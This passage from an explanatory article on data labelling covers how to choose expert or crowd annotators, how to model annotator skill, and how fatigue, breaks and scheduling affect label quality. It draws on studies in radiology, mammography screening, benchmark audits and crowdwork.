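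Gold items help with some of these problems. During the expectation step, the team can fix the classes of the gold items at their known values and estimate only the rest, as Carpenter did. A few gold items are enough to show that a pool of annotators has the classes reversed, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that a few known labels also reduce errors in the estimated matrices. In the slang example, though, the gold items have to include coded insults, so whoever writes the key must know the slang.

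## Finding annotators who know enough

Writing an answer key takes expertise, but labelling the ordinary items may not. A team can check this with a small pilot in which a few experts and a few novices label the same items, then compare the two groups' errors on each kind of item.

An average over all cases can hide a larger gap between experts and less experienced annotators on the hard ones. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) checked 506 X-ray reports by specialists and 500 by residents, who are doctors still in training, against the agreed reading of two senior bone radiologists. Specialists missed something on 5.7% of X-rays and residents on 7.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When an injury was obvious, the miss rates were 4.9% and 8.4%. When it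 was subtle, they were 33% and 51%. The gap on subtle injuries wasn't significant either, but with only 103 such cases the study could easily have failed to confirm a real difference of this size. If the difference is real, a team labelling X-rays needs specialists mainly for the quarter of abnormal X-rays with subtle injuries, but someone first has to identify those X-rays.

If the experts in a pilot disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the novices, hiring more experts probably won't help. The disagreement is more likely to come from the instructions or the categories.

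### What a credential guarantees

An annotator with a degree or a licence once met a standard in the field, but may still not know the answer to a particular item, or may label it carelessly.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. Its questions and answers came mostly from academics and people with graduate degrees. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry questions with human reviewers and AI tools, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

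Other checks give lower figures, partly because they use other criteria. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions closely and found 16 with a wrong or physically impossible answer. Others had several defensible answers. One question about metal fatigue depends on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. Ten million and one million are both standard choices, but the answer key contains only the result for ten million.

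Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough re-examination, *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many revisions corrected notation or the written solution behind a correct answer, so it doesn't follow that most of the answers were wrong. AI models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on text questions where the team changed the problem or the answer itself. Some of that rise may be circular, since the team used AI models to help find and check the corrections.

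The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, so none of these figures is an error rate for ordinary expert labelling. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. The models are marked wrong on all 50, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. The key is then wrong for 21% of the 240 questions kept, although the experts erred on only 5% of those they submitted. A team that asks people to recheck the items its classifier got wrong will find a similar concentration of bad labels. Even so, the audits show that an expert's answer can't be assumed to be correct.

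### Why confidence is a weak filter

Asking annotators how sure they are takes almost no extra effort. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this with ten security analysts at a financial company, who judged whether outgoing emails might be leaking data. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw subject lines, file names and details of the sender, but not the message or the attachments. Investigators who had read everything provided the correct labels.

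Analysts who reported more confidence tended to give fewer correct labels (a correlation of −0.55). Those who had trained better-performing classifiers gave more correct labels and reported lower confidence than the others. The weaker group was right less than half the time in most rounds, and its accuracy tended to fall as its confidence rose, whereas in the stronger group accuracy and confidence rose together. Recruiting the most confident analysts would therefore have tended to select the less accurate ones.

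Ten people is a small sample. The relationship between confidence and accuracy differed between the groups, but not quite significantly (p = 0.052), and neither group's trend was significant alone. The split also guarantees some difference in accuracy, since better labels train better classifiers, but it does not explain why the stronger group was less confident.

Confidence may still help to rank one person's labels. In an earlier study at the same company, Chung and colleagues found that classifiers trained by analysts working alone improved more after rounds in which the analyst was more confident (a correlation of 0.44). A team can collect confidence ratings on gold items to check whether each annotator is right more often when more confident, and use the ratings of those who are.

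Some systems let annotators decline to answer. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) counts "I have no idea!" as a legitimate annotation. This option works for annotators who know their limits, but overconfident ones will seldom choose it.

### Tests, trial batches and training

A qualification test measures the skill directly. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), a collection of videos showing early signs of danger such as arson, applicants labelled 50 videos that experts had already labelled. To qualify, they had to match the experts on more than 98% of category labels and more than 90% of timestamps and descriptions. Seven people joined the final pool.

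If each video has one category label, an applicant must label all 50 correctly to score "more than 98%". Someone who labels 98% of such videos correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). About 8% of applicants with 95% accuracy would also pass by luck, and they would go on to mislabel about 5% of videos. A second test on new videos would remove nearly all of them, along with many of the better applicants. A longer test with a lower pass mark would separate the two groups more fairly.

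A test's questions determine what it can detect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studies AI-assisted labelling of subjective material, took its four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Easy questions like these catch people who haven't understood the task, but reveal little about how well people label borderline items. A test of slang also needs innocent messages that contain the same words as the insults, or people could pass by flagging every unfamiliar expression.

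Applicants try harder than usual when they know they are being tested. A trial batch of ordinary work with hidden gold items is closer to the real job, and it also exposes misread instructions and unworkable speed. But it can easily miss a gap in knowledge that is rarely needed. If coded insults make up 4% of messages, a random batch of 50 has a 13% chance of containing none, so the team should add extra ones. A trial also doesn't predict how people will work once they have the job and have spent many hours on it. With remote workers, neither a test nor a trial proves that the applicant worked without help from another person or an AI model.

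Training can make a novice a usable annotator. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had two experienced annotators mark opinions in 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews. After each of five batches, they discussed their disagreements and tightened the guidelines, and their agreement score rose from 63% to 77%. Five of the security analysts, who labelled the same emails without feedback or discussion, agreed less over successive rounds. These results fit the idea that feedback helps, but neither study compared trained annotators with untrained ones on the same items.

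Annotators may also agree more after training because they have all learned the trainer's mistakes, so someone else should write the answer key for the final test.

### One expert or several novices

Suppose a team can choose between one expert who is right 90% of the time and a group of novices who are each right 70% of the time on a two-class task. If the novices make independent mistakes, the majority vote of an odd number n of them is right with probability

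Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where p is each novice's accuracy and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of them are right.

| Annotators voting | Each 60% accurate | Each 70% accurate | Each 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| 9 | 73% | 90% | 98% |

Matching the expert takes about 40 novices at 60% accuracy or nine at 70%, while three at 80% come close to matching the expert. A little training can therefore save more money than a lower price per label. The crowdworkers in the restaurant study cost about £0.41 for three labels on a sentence. Nine labels would cost about £1.23, so it makes more sense to hire an expert who charges less than that per sentence.

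The calculation overestimates accuracy when novices share a misconception. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time, but 20% of the items contain slang that none of them knows, and they all get those wrong. On the remaining items each is right 87.5% of the time. Three novices now reach 77%, just below the 78% in the table, so a pilot with three people per item would hardly reveal the problem. Nine reach 80% instead of 90%, and adding more novices cannot improve on that.

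In the restaurant study, voting could correct a misconception held by two students, who misread the guidelines and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Each sentence had three student annotators, and agreement collapsed in two of the five batches, which suggests that the two students worked on different batches. If so, the other two annotators in each batch could outvote the mistaken one. If both students had worked on the same batch, they would have outvoted the third annotator.

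### What comparisons of experts and crowds have found

The best-known early evidence supported using crowd workers. In *Cheap and Fast — But Is It Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues collected ten Mechanical Turk labels per item for five language tasks. On average, it took four workers to match one expert at rating the emotions in newspaper headlines. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, their majority vote agreed with the answer key on 89.7% of pairs, close to the 91% to 96% agreement between experts. These tasks required fluency and careful reading, so the "non-experts" already had most of the expertise they needed.

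Donhauser and colleagues show that the answer can change with the task, even on the same kind of text. Crowdworkers, students and an expert labelled 1,000 restaurant sentences, with three crowdworkers and three students per sentence. In the simpler task, they chose a topic, such as food or service, and a sentiment. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words the opinion was about. The researchers trained classifiers on each set of labels and scored them by F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false findings. These are the scores of a language model fine-tuned on each set.

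| Source of training labels | Topic and sentiment | With exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task the expert gained less than a point, but on the harder one the gain over the crowd was six points with one method and nearly 13 with another. The expert was one doctoral student, who had the further advantage of having helped to produce the original dataset and of correcting its labels instead of starting afresh. Some of the gain may come from knowing the project's conventions about where a phrase begins and ends, which good training could have taught the crowd.

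The same study also had an AI model label each sentence five times. On the harder task, the five runs agreed 90% of the time, compared with 51% for the students. Yet classifiers trained on the model's majority labels performed about as well as those trained on the students' labels. Five runs of one model share its systematic errors, so a majority vote corrects only the errors that vary between runs.

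Crowds have done well on everyday perception. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) used the crowd's answers to estimate the probability that an object in a photograph belonged to a given class, and three experts then judged a sample. The experts gave high probabilities to objects that the crowd found clear, medium probabilities to ambiguous objects and low probabilities to objects that the crowd rejected. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), people rated charts and dashboards on a five-point scale. On average, crowd ratings differed from the experts' by 0.54 to 0.59 points and from each other by 0.64 to 0.70. The experts' ratings were therefore near the middle of the crowd's, though this doesn't show that the experts were right about good design.

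Experts, too, can do better together than alone. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts diagnosed why automatic explanations of a neural network's internal features had failed. Pairs of experts had F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.54 out of 1, and all three together scored 0.62, above any expert alone. But only one expert had labelled 200 of the 233 features in the answer key, so most of the gain probably came from people having labelled more of the features by hand, and little from experts correcting each other.

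Adding experts of uneven skill also may not help. In the first email study, Chung and colleagues found that a classifier that five analysts trained together did no better than classifiers that individuals trained. The study had only one such group and counted an email as suspicious if two of the five analysts thought so, so the result may be due as much to that rule or to chance as to the mixture of skills.

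### Adjudication

When experts disagree, someone has to settle the label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who run annotation projects, uses "adjudication" for any process that determines an item's final annotation. In medicine the word usually has a narrower meaning, in which experts label independently and then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus.

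Discussion lets a correct minority persuade the majority, whereas a vote overrules it. For example, if only one of three doctors sees a tiny haemorrhage, that doctor can point it out to the others. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in a study of diabetic eye disease. They compared other gradings of eye photographs with the consensus that three retinal specialists reached through discussion. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists found only 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, although it gave few false alarms. Missed microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels, were a common cause of errors in the vote.

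Those researchers adjudicated only a small part of their data and used it to tune a classifier trained on a much larger set of ordinary grades. This tuning, together with sharper images, greatly improved the classifier. The approach is an economical use of expensive experts, who are most useful for test items, gold items and cases where other annotators disagree.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam by having two groups of experts propose repairs separately before a third group chose or combined them. Without this separation, a confident or senior person can sway the others before they have formed a view. Adjudication doesn't remove errors that all the experts share, and a question nobody can resolve should stay unresolved. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 undecided questions with notes on the kind of specialist each one needs.

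### Models in which skill depends on the item

The Dawid and Skene model gives each annotator the same chance of being right on every item of a class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) proposed a model for two-class tasks, GLAD, that takes the item's difficulty into account. If p is the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α × β

where α is the annotator's skill and β, which cannot be negative, is the item's ease. On an item with ease 2.2, someone with skill 1 is right 90% of the time and someone with skill 0.5 is right 75% of the time. On a hard item with ease 0.4, the figures are 60% and 55%. At ease zero everybody is tossing a coin. A skill of zero describes a spammer, and a negative one describes somebody who is usually wrong.

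As with Dawid and Skene's model, the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the other parameters. Disagreeing with the other annotators lowers an annotator's estimated skill less on a hard item than on an easy one. With only three labels per item, however, the ease estimates are rough, and a split vote may mean that the item is hard or that one of the three annotators was careless.

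GLAD also assumes that annotators get closer to guessing as items get harder, which the X-ray results call into question. Judging by the obvious injuries, residents had about 0.8 times the specialists' skill on the model's scale. Given that specialists missed 33% of subtle injuries, the model predicts that residents would miss about 36%, but they missed 51%. The samples were small and the two groups read different X-rays. Still, a doctor who doesn't see a fracture writes "normal" rather than guessing. GLAD can't represent an item that fools most honest annotators, because it gives anyone with positive skill at least a 50% chance of being right on every item.

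Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, subtract difficulty from skill instead of multiplying. With skill d, difficulty t and a steepness a that can vary between people, an honest annotator can solve the item with probability

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(d − t)))

and otherwise picks one of the K classes at random, for a total accuracy of s + (1 − s)/K. In a two-class task, someone whose skill equals the item's difficulty is right 75% of the time. Kurve and colleagues found their methods especially useful when a few skilled workers were hidden in a large unskilled crowd, because the skilled ones agree with each other while the rest answer more or less at random. That advantage disappears if the crowd shares a misconception.

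A single skill score cannot show that two annotators have different specialities. For example, annotators A and B might sort messages into three equally common classes and each be strong on a different class.

| True class | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 95% | 60% |
| Threat | 60% | 95% |
| Acceptable | 98% | 98% |

When A and B miss a scam or a threat, they label it acceptable, and their few errors on acceptable messages are split equally between the other two labels. Both are right 84% of the time overall, so a model with one score per person gives them equal weight and cannot break a tie between them, but a model that uses their confusion matrices can. If A answers "scam" and B answers "acceptable", the probability that the message is a scam is 97%. If A answers "acceptable" and B answers "scam", the probability is 75%, because A seldom misses a scam.

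A confusion matrix still treats all items within a class alike, so it can't represent someone who catches ordinary insults and misses coded ones. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) addressed this in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* by placing each item at a point x in a space of a few hidden characteristics. Annotator j perceives that point with some random error of size σⱼ, gives each characteristic a personal weight, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a personal threshold τⱼ. With weights wⱼ scaled to length one, the probability of a "yes" is

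Φ((wⱼ · x − τⱼ) / σⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The three quantities separate problems with different remedies. A large σⱼ means that the person is erratic, an unusual τⱼ that they are too strict or too lenient, and unusual weights that they are judging something else. When the researchers asked workers which photographs showed ducks, the model revealed groups with different ideas of a duck, some of which also included grebes or geese. Those workers needed a better definition of a duck.

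Because the model infers x from the labels, it can't place an item that nobody has labelled. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010) used features that the computer can read from the item itself, such as the words in a message or measurements from a scan. In their model for two-class tasks, annotator j is right about an item with features x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(wⱼ · x + γⱼ)))

where γⱼ sets the annotator's general level and the weights wⱼ show how each feature raises or lowers it. Take a single feature that equals 1 if a message contains certain slang and 0 if it doesn't. With γ = 3 and w = −4.4, an annotator is right on 95% of ordinary messages and 20% of those with the slang. The model learns these weights together with the classifier. It can therefore predict who will do well on a new item, which is what a system needs to send items to specialists.

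In this form, accuracy depends on the features but not on the true class. The model therefore applies the annotator's 80% error rate to all messages with the slang, including harmless ones, and treats the label "acceptable" as evidence of abuse. This inference is correct for coded insults but not when the same word is used innocently. Teams that expect such errors need a model that combines features with a confusion matrix.

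Apparent specialities can also come from chance. In the X-ray study, specialists judged about 95% of shoulders correctly and residents about 83%, while on knees residents scored 97% and specialists 89%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a team should check the pattern on new X-rays before assigning the knees to residents.

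## Planning work so that tired annotators do less damage

An annotator who knows the subject can still label worse at the end of an afternoon, or in the sixth week of a project, than at the start. The obvious cause is fatigue, which a break or a night's sleep should cure. Over weeks, an annotator may also take less care because exams or another job compete for their time, and a night's sleep won't fix that. Boredom can make even a rested annotator fall back on stock answers, and a change of task may then help more than a rest. Standards can also drift. Someone who has read a thousand vicious messages may start to pass ones that are merely rude, even while working as carefully as ever, and needs to review the guidelines.

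A falling score looks much the same whichever of these is behind it, so the team needs records that can separate them.

### Rare signals and the vigilance decrement

Research on attention over time began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement.

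Guidance for British cervical screening laboratories calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30 minutes. Yet in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four studies that had looked for it in real working conditions.

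An annotator who catches less abuse in the third hour may have become worse at recognising it, or may just want more evidence before flagging a message. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means the annotator tells the classes apart better, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to flag an item. Here are two ways a hypothetical moderator's hit rate could fall from 90% to 80%.

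| | Abuse caught | Acceptable messages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Third hour, worse at telling them apart | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Third hour, more reluctant to flag | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |

Rest is the natural remedy for the case in the second row, and a reminder of the guidelines for the case in the third. A team with enough gold items in each class can calculate both numbers. Studies that report only the hit rate can't distinguish the two cases, and the term "vigilance decrement" also blurs them. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as either a fall in sensitivity (the hit rate) or a rise in specificity (the share of negatives correctly passed).

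Breast screening provides the largest test on real work. Readers go through long batches of X-rays in which fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and later tests show who was right. In England, two readers examine each woman's X-rays. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 screening centres, covering 1,194,147 women. For half of the batches, both readers worked in the same order. For the rest, one worked in reverse, so that if the readers' attention flagged towards the end, it would flag on different women. Readers found cancer in 0.87% of women when they used the same order and 0.88% when one worked in reverse, a difference that chance could easily explain.

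Readers found cancers at the same rate throughout a batch, so there was no decline in detection for the reversal to correct. The share of women they called back for further tests (the recall rate) did fall, from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth. Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the 2024 analysis followed the same readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Detection still did not fall, but the modelled recall rate dropped from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55.

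Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this as a change in readers' threshold for recall. English readers start a session by recalling women on slight evidence, so becoming stricter mostly removes false alarms. The same shift can do harm where readers start out stricter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases after a break, but the number of cancers found fell by 5%.

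A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar blip disappears. Mammogram readers also choose their own pace and breaks. Most labelling resembles mammography in both respects, but moderating a live video stream is closer to radar, as is labelling with software that moves on after a fixed time. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners is consistent with this distinction. It found little sign of a decline at low or medium workloads but a clear one when bags came quickly. Motivation may matter too, because mammogram readers examine at least 5,000 women a year and know what a missed cancer means, unlike someone paid cents to sort product photographs.

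### After a full day's work

Many experts label data on top of another job. Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, describes an experiment close to their situation. Forty radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before any clinical reading and once after a day of it. She reports that their accuracy fell by 4% or more after the day's reading. They also took longer to look directly at a fracture.

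*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews this experiment and several like it. Some of these experiments report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. AUC doesn't depend on the reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal, so a fall suggests that the reader has become worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones.

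| Comparison | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a clinical day, fractures on X-rays | 40 | AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852 |
| Before and after a clinical day, lung nodules on CT scans | 44 | Residents fell from 79% to 75%; no significant change for senior radiologists |
| Rested readers and others after eight hours' work, major fractures on CT scans | 20 in each group | AUC 0.944 and 0.945 |
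| A daytime session and the morning after a night shift, bone X-rays | 12 | AUC fell from 0.926 to 0.806 |
| Earlier work and the last two hours of shifts over ten hours | 10 residents | Major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% |

The night shift impaired performance by far the most, while a working day had no apparent effect on the detection of major fractures, which are hard to miss. We would expect this if tired readers mostly miss difficult cases, but the experiments are too small and too different from one another to prove it. The first four experiments also took place under test conditions. The fifth used real reports, as did a study of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and heavier workloads were both associated with more major discrepancies.

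Other studies of real reports have had different results. In the Finnish X-ray study from the previous section, Huhtanen and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts (p = 0.57). But with 99 errors across three shifts, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. A doctor who has just started a night shift may also be better rested than one finishing a day shift.

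Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found that senior radiologists at a hospital near Shanghai corrected fewer of the juniors' reports later in a shift. They corrected 28.9% of the reports written early in day shifts and 22.2% of those written later. On night shifts, the share fell from 22.9% to 19.0%. But the workload also fell, from about 30 reports an hour to 24 during the day and to 10 in the second half of the night. The senior radiologists worked shifts too, so some of the drop in corrections could be due to their own tiredness.

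The before-and-after experiments are the better guide for a labelling team because they compare readers on a controlled task. An expert who labels in the evening, after a full day in the clinic, will probably score a few points lower on hard items. Teams should not schedule anyone to label on the morning after a night shift.

### Weeks of labelling with three students

The studies so far cover hours of work, but Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed a labelling project for ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. They trained on 65 of them, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

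Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and the fifth. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one in five, because there were five labels. Two students therefore gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention but doesn't show the decline.

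Two of the students also produced increasingly long runs of the same label, which the researchers interpreted as labelling without much thought. Speed didn't predict agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when kappa was steady, and kappa fell most after their speed had levelled off. They spent as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and the last student's label on the same tweet.

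| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or even label the same tweets together in real time.

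The table fits at least as well with the students having conferred. They typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet, so to label the same one within a minute they had to be only a few tweets apart. Three people working separately would rarely stay that close for 901 tweets, so they were probably working at the same time, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them talking. Conferring would also explain why kappa drops sharply after the first minute and then stays level for a day. Changes in energy or standards explain that pattern less well, because neither changes much in ten minutes.

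The time gap is also confounded with the stage of the project. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Short gaps therefore came mostly from students fresh from training, and long ones from students with tests and deadlines, as the researchers' comparison with the university calendar indicates. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be a fairer test.

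Without an answer key, we can't tell whether accuracy fell. Most of the disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgement was negative, but Setswana political comment is often ironic or indirect. Each student may have come to apply that rule consistently but differently from the others. The later batches may also have contained harder tweets. The researchers found that a tweet's length and how clearly software recognised it as Setswana made almost no difference to agreement, but neither measures irony.

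### Months of labelling on Mechanical Turk

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, using about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. For workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, the researchers compared the start of each worker's time on the project with the end.

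| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The researchers used other workers' majority votes as the answer key, and their own judgements matched those votes on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000. Workers showed signs of boredom, as wording became slightly more repetitive and about 7% of those describing images eventually wrote stock phrases that would suit almost any picture. These phrases were usually correct, so the accuracy figures don't reflect them.

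The study could also fail to detect a decline within sessions, because it measures time as a percentage of each person's working life. If someone works ten sessions of equal length and tires in the same way during each, every tenth of that working life contains one whole session, so the graph is flat. The study shows that long-serving workers didn't get worse over the months, but it doesn't show whether they should take a break after two hours.

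These workers could also stop whenever they liked. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers varied the accuracy required for payment and whether workers could see their own score. Accuracy hardly changed, but when the requirement was 96% and workers could see their score, 200 of 267 stopped once they fell below 96%. Workers who struggle tend to leave, so those who remain at the end don't represent everyone who started. By contrast, each student in the Setswana project had to label every tweet, and the last batch overlapped with end-of-semester preparations.

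Hata and colleagues then used only each worker's first five tasks to predict their accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks. The predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for assuming that every worker had average accuracy. Each task had 14 questions and answers, so five tasks provide a fair-sized sample of 70 items. The predictions cover only people who went on to complete at least 200 tasks. An error of 3.4 points is also not trivial when the average worker was wrong about 12% of the time.

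Steady quality is a good reason to use early work to choose annotators. The researchers also suggest using fewer gold items once a worker has proved reliable, on the grounds that the worker's quality doesn't vary. A team that removes gold items altogether loses its means of noticing when quality does vary, and annotators who can't easily leave are the most likely to need monitoring.

### What short breaks do

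Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested breaks on Mechanical Turk workers in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. They gave the workers at least an hour's worth of tasks and interrupted some workers with a comic to read or a small gambling game. Each combination of task and break, including no break, had 30 workers, and the researchers adjusted the pay so that workers lost no money by taking breaks. The published regression coefficients imply the following amounts of work, where the group without breaks is 1.

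| Task | With game breaks | With comic breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.8 |
| Identifying the subject of images | 0.5 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Breaks kept people working longer on the two tasks that required thought. On the quick image task, the game made people leave sooner, although that result only just reached significance (p = 0.042) and was one of six comparisons. Accuracy on gold items improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. The experiment therefore supports using breaks to keep annotators, but does not establish whether breaks improve the labels.

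In a classroom experiment, *Sustaining student concentration* (2025), students remembered more with short breaks, averaging 65.1% on quizzes compared with 56.4% without. Scores still fell over a session, but less with breaks (from 81.3% to 55.6%) than without (from 82.5% to 51.5%). Listening to a lecture is quite different from labelling, since a student who drifts off can't go back to what they missed.

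Laboratory work gives a rough idea of how long a break should be. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* cites earlier experiments in which about ten minutes was enough to restore performance. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, sitting still and exercising worked about equally well. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' shifts, reports that attention improves only for about the first half-hour after a break. The review recommends a break at least every two hours, but finds conflicting evidence on the best length.

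Letting people choose when to stop seems to do no harm. In the baggage study, one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while another could work for up to an hour and stop when they chose. Both detected the same share of fake threats, and screeners reported being more engaged when they had the choice.

Breaks also change how readily annotators flag a case. Mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day. The rate fell as they read on, rose to 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, then fell again. Labels made just after a break may therefore include more false alarms than those made just before it.

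### Setting up the work

Few of the usual recommendations have been through an experiment on labelling.

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Breaks that annotators choose | Tested on baggage screeners, with no loss of detection |
| Short scheduled breaks | Tested on crowdworkers: more work on some tasks, no significant gain in accuracy |
| A different item order for each annotator | Tested on mammogram readers, with no gain where detection did not decline |
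| A fixed window for finishing a batch | Proposed |
| Calibration items that recur in each batch | Proposed |
| Kappa for each batch | Proposed |
| An alert on long runs of one label | Proposed |

**Session length and breaks.** For self-paced work, a sensible starting point is to let annotators rest when they want and to require a break after two hours. If items appear at a fixed speed and the important ones are rare, requiring a break after 30 minutes is safer. These limits are extrapolated from radar, air traffic control and mammography, so a team should adjust them to its own gold results. Annotators paid by the label lose money when they rest, which is an argument for paying them by the hour or paying for breaks. Krupinski also passes on the "20-20-20" rule for tired eyes: every 20 minutes, look at something at least 20 feet away for 20 seconds. This takes almost no time, but she offers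 it as common sense and cites no trial.

**Item order.** Shuffling the items separately for each annotator spreads the errors from any decline in accuracy more evenly across the items. Suppose three annotators are each right on 95% of items in the first half of a session and 75% in the second, with independent mistakes. If they all work in the same order, their majority vote is right on 99% of the early items and 84% of the late ones, or 92% overall. With separate random orders, it is right on about 94% of items throughout. The overall gain is small, but only about one item in eight gets all three of its labels from tired people, instead of one in two. If accuracy doesn't decline, as in the mammography trial, shuffling doesn't improve it, but shuffling still makes copying harder because annotators sitting side by side see different items. Messages that make sense only as part of a conversation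 have to stay together.

**Completion windows.** At the students' pace, a batch of 500 tweets takes 1.25 to 3 hours, so a 48-hour window leaves room for several sittings. The window may help mainly by preventing anyone from finishing weeks late, after they have half forgotten the guidelines. When a window falls in an exam week, moving the batch makes more sense than enforcing the deadline. Having annotators label the same items together in real time is a worse idea, because it would raise kappa even if the labels did not improve. They can instead discuss a separate set of examples and then label the batch alone.

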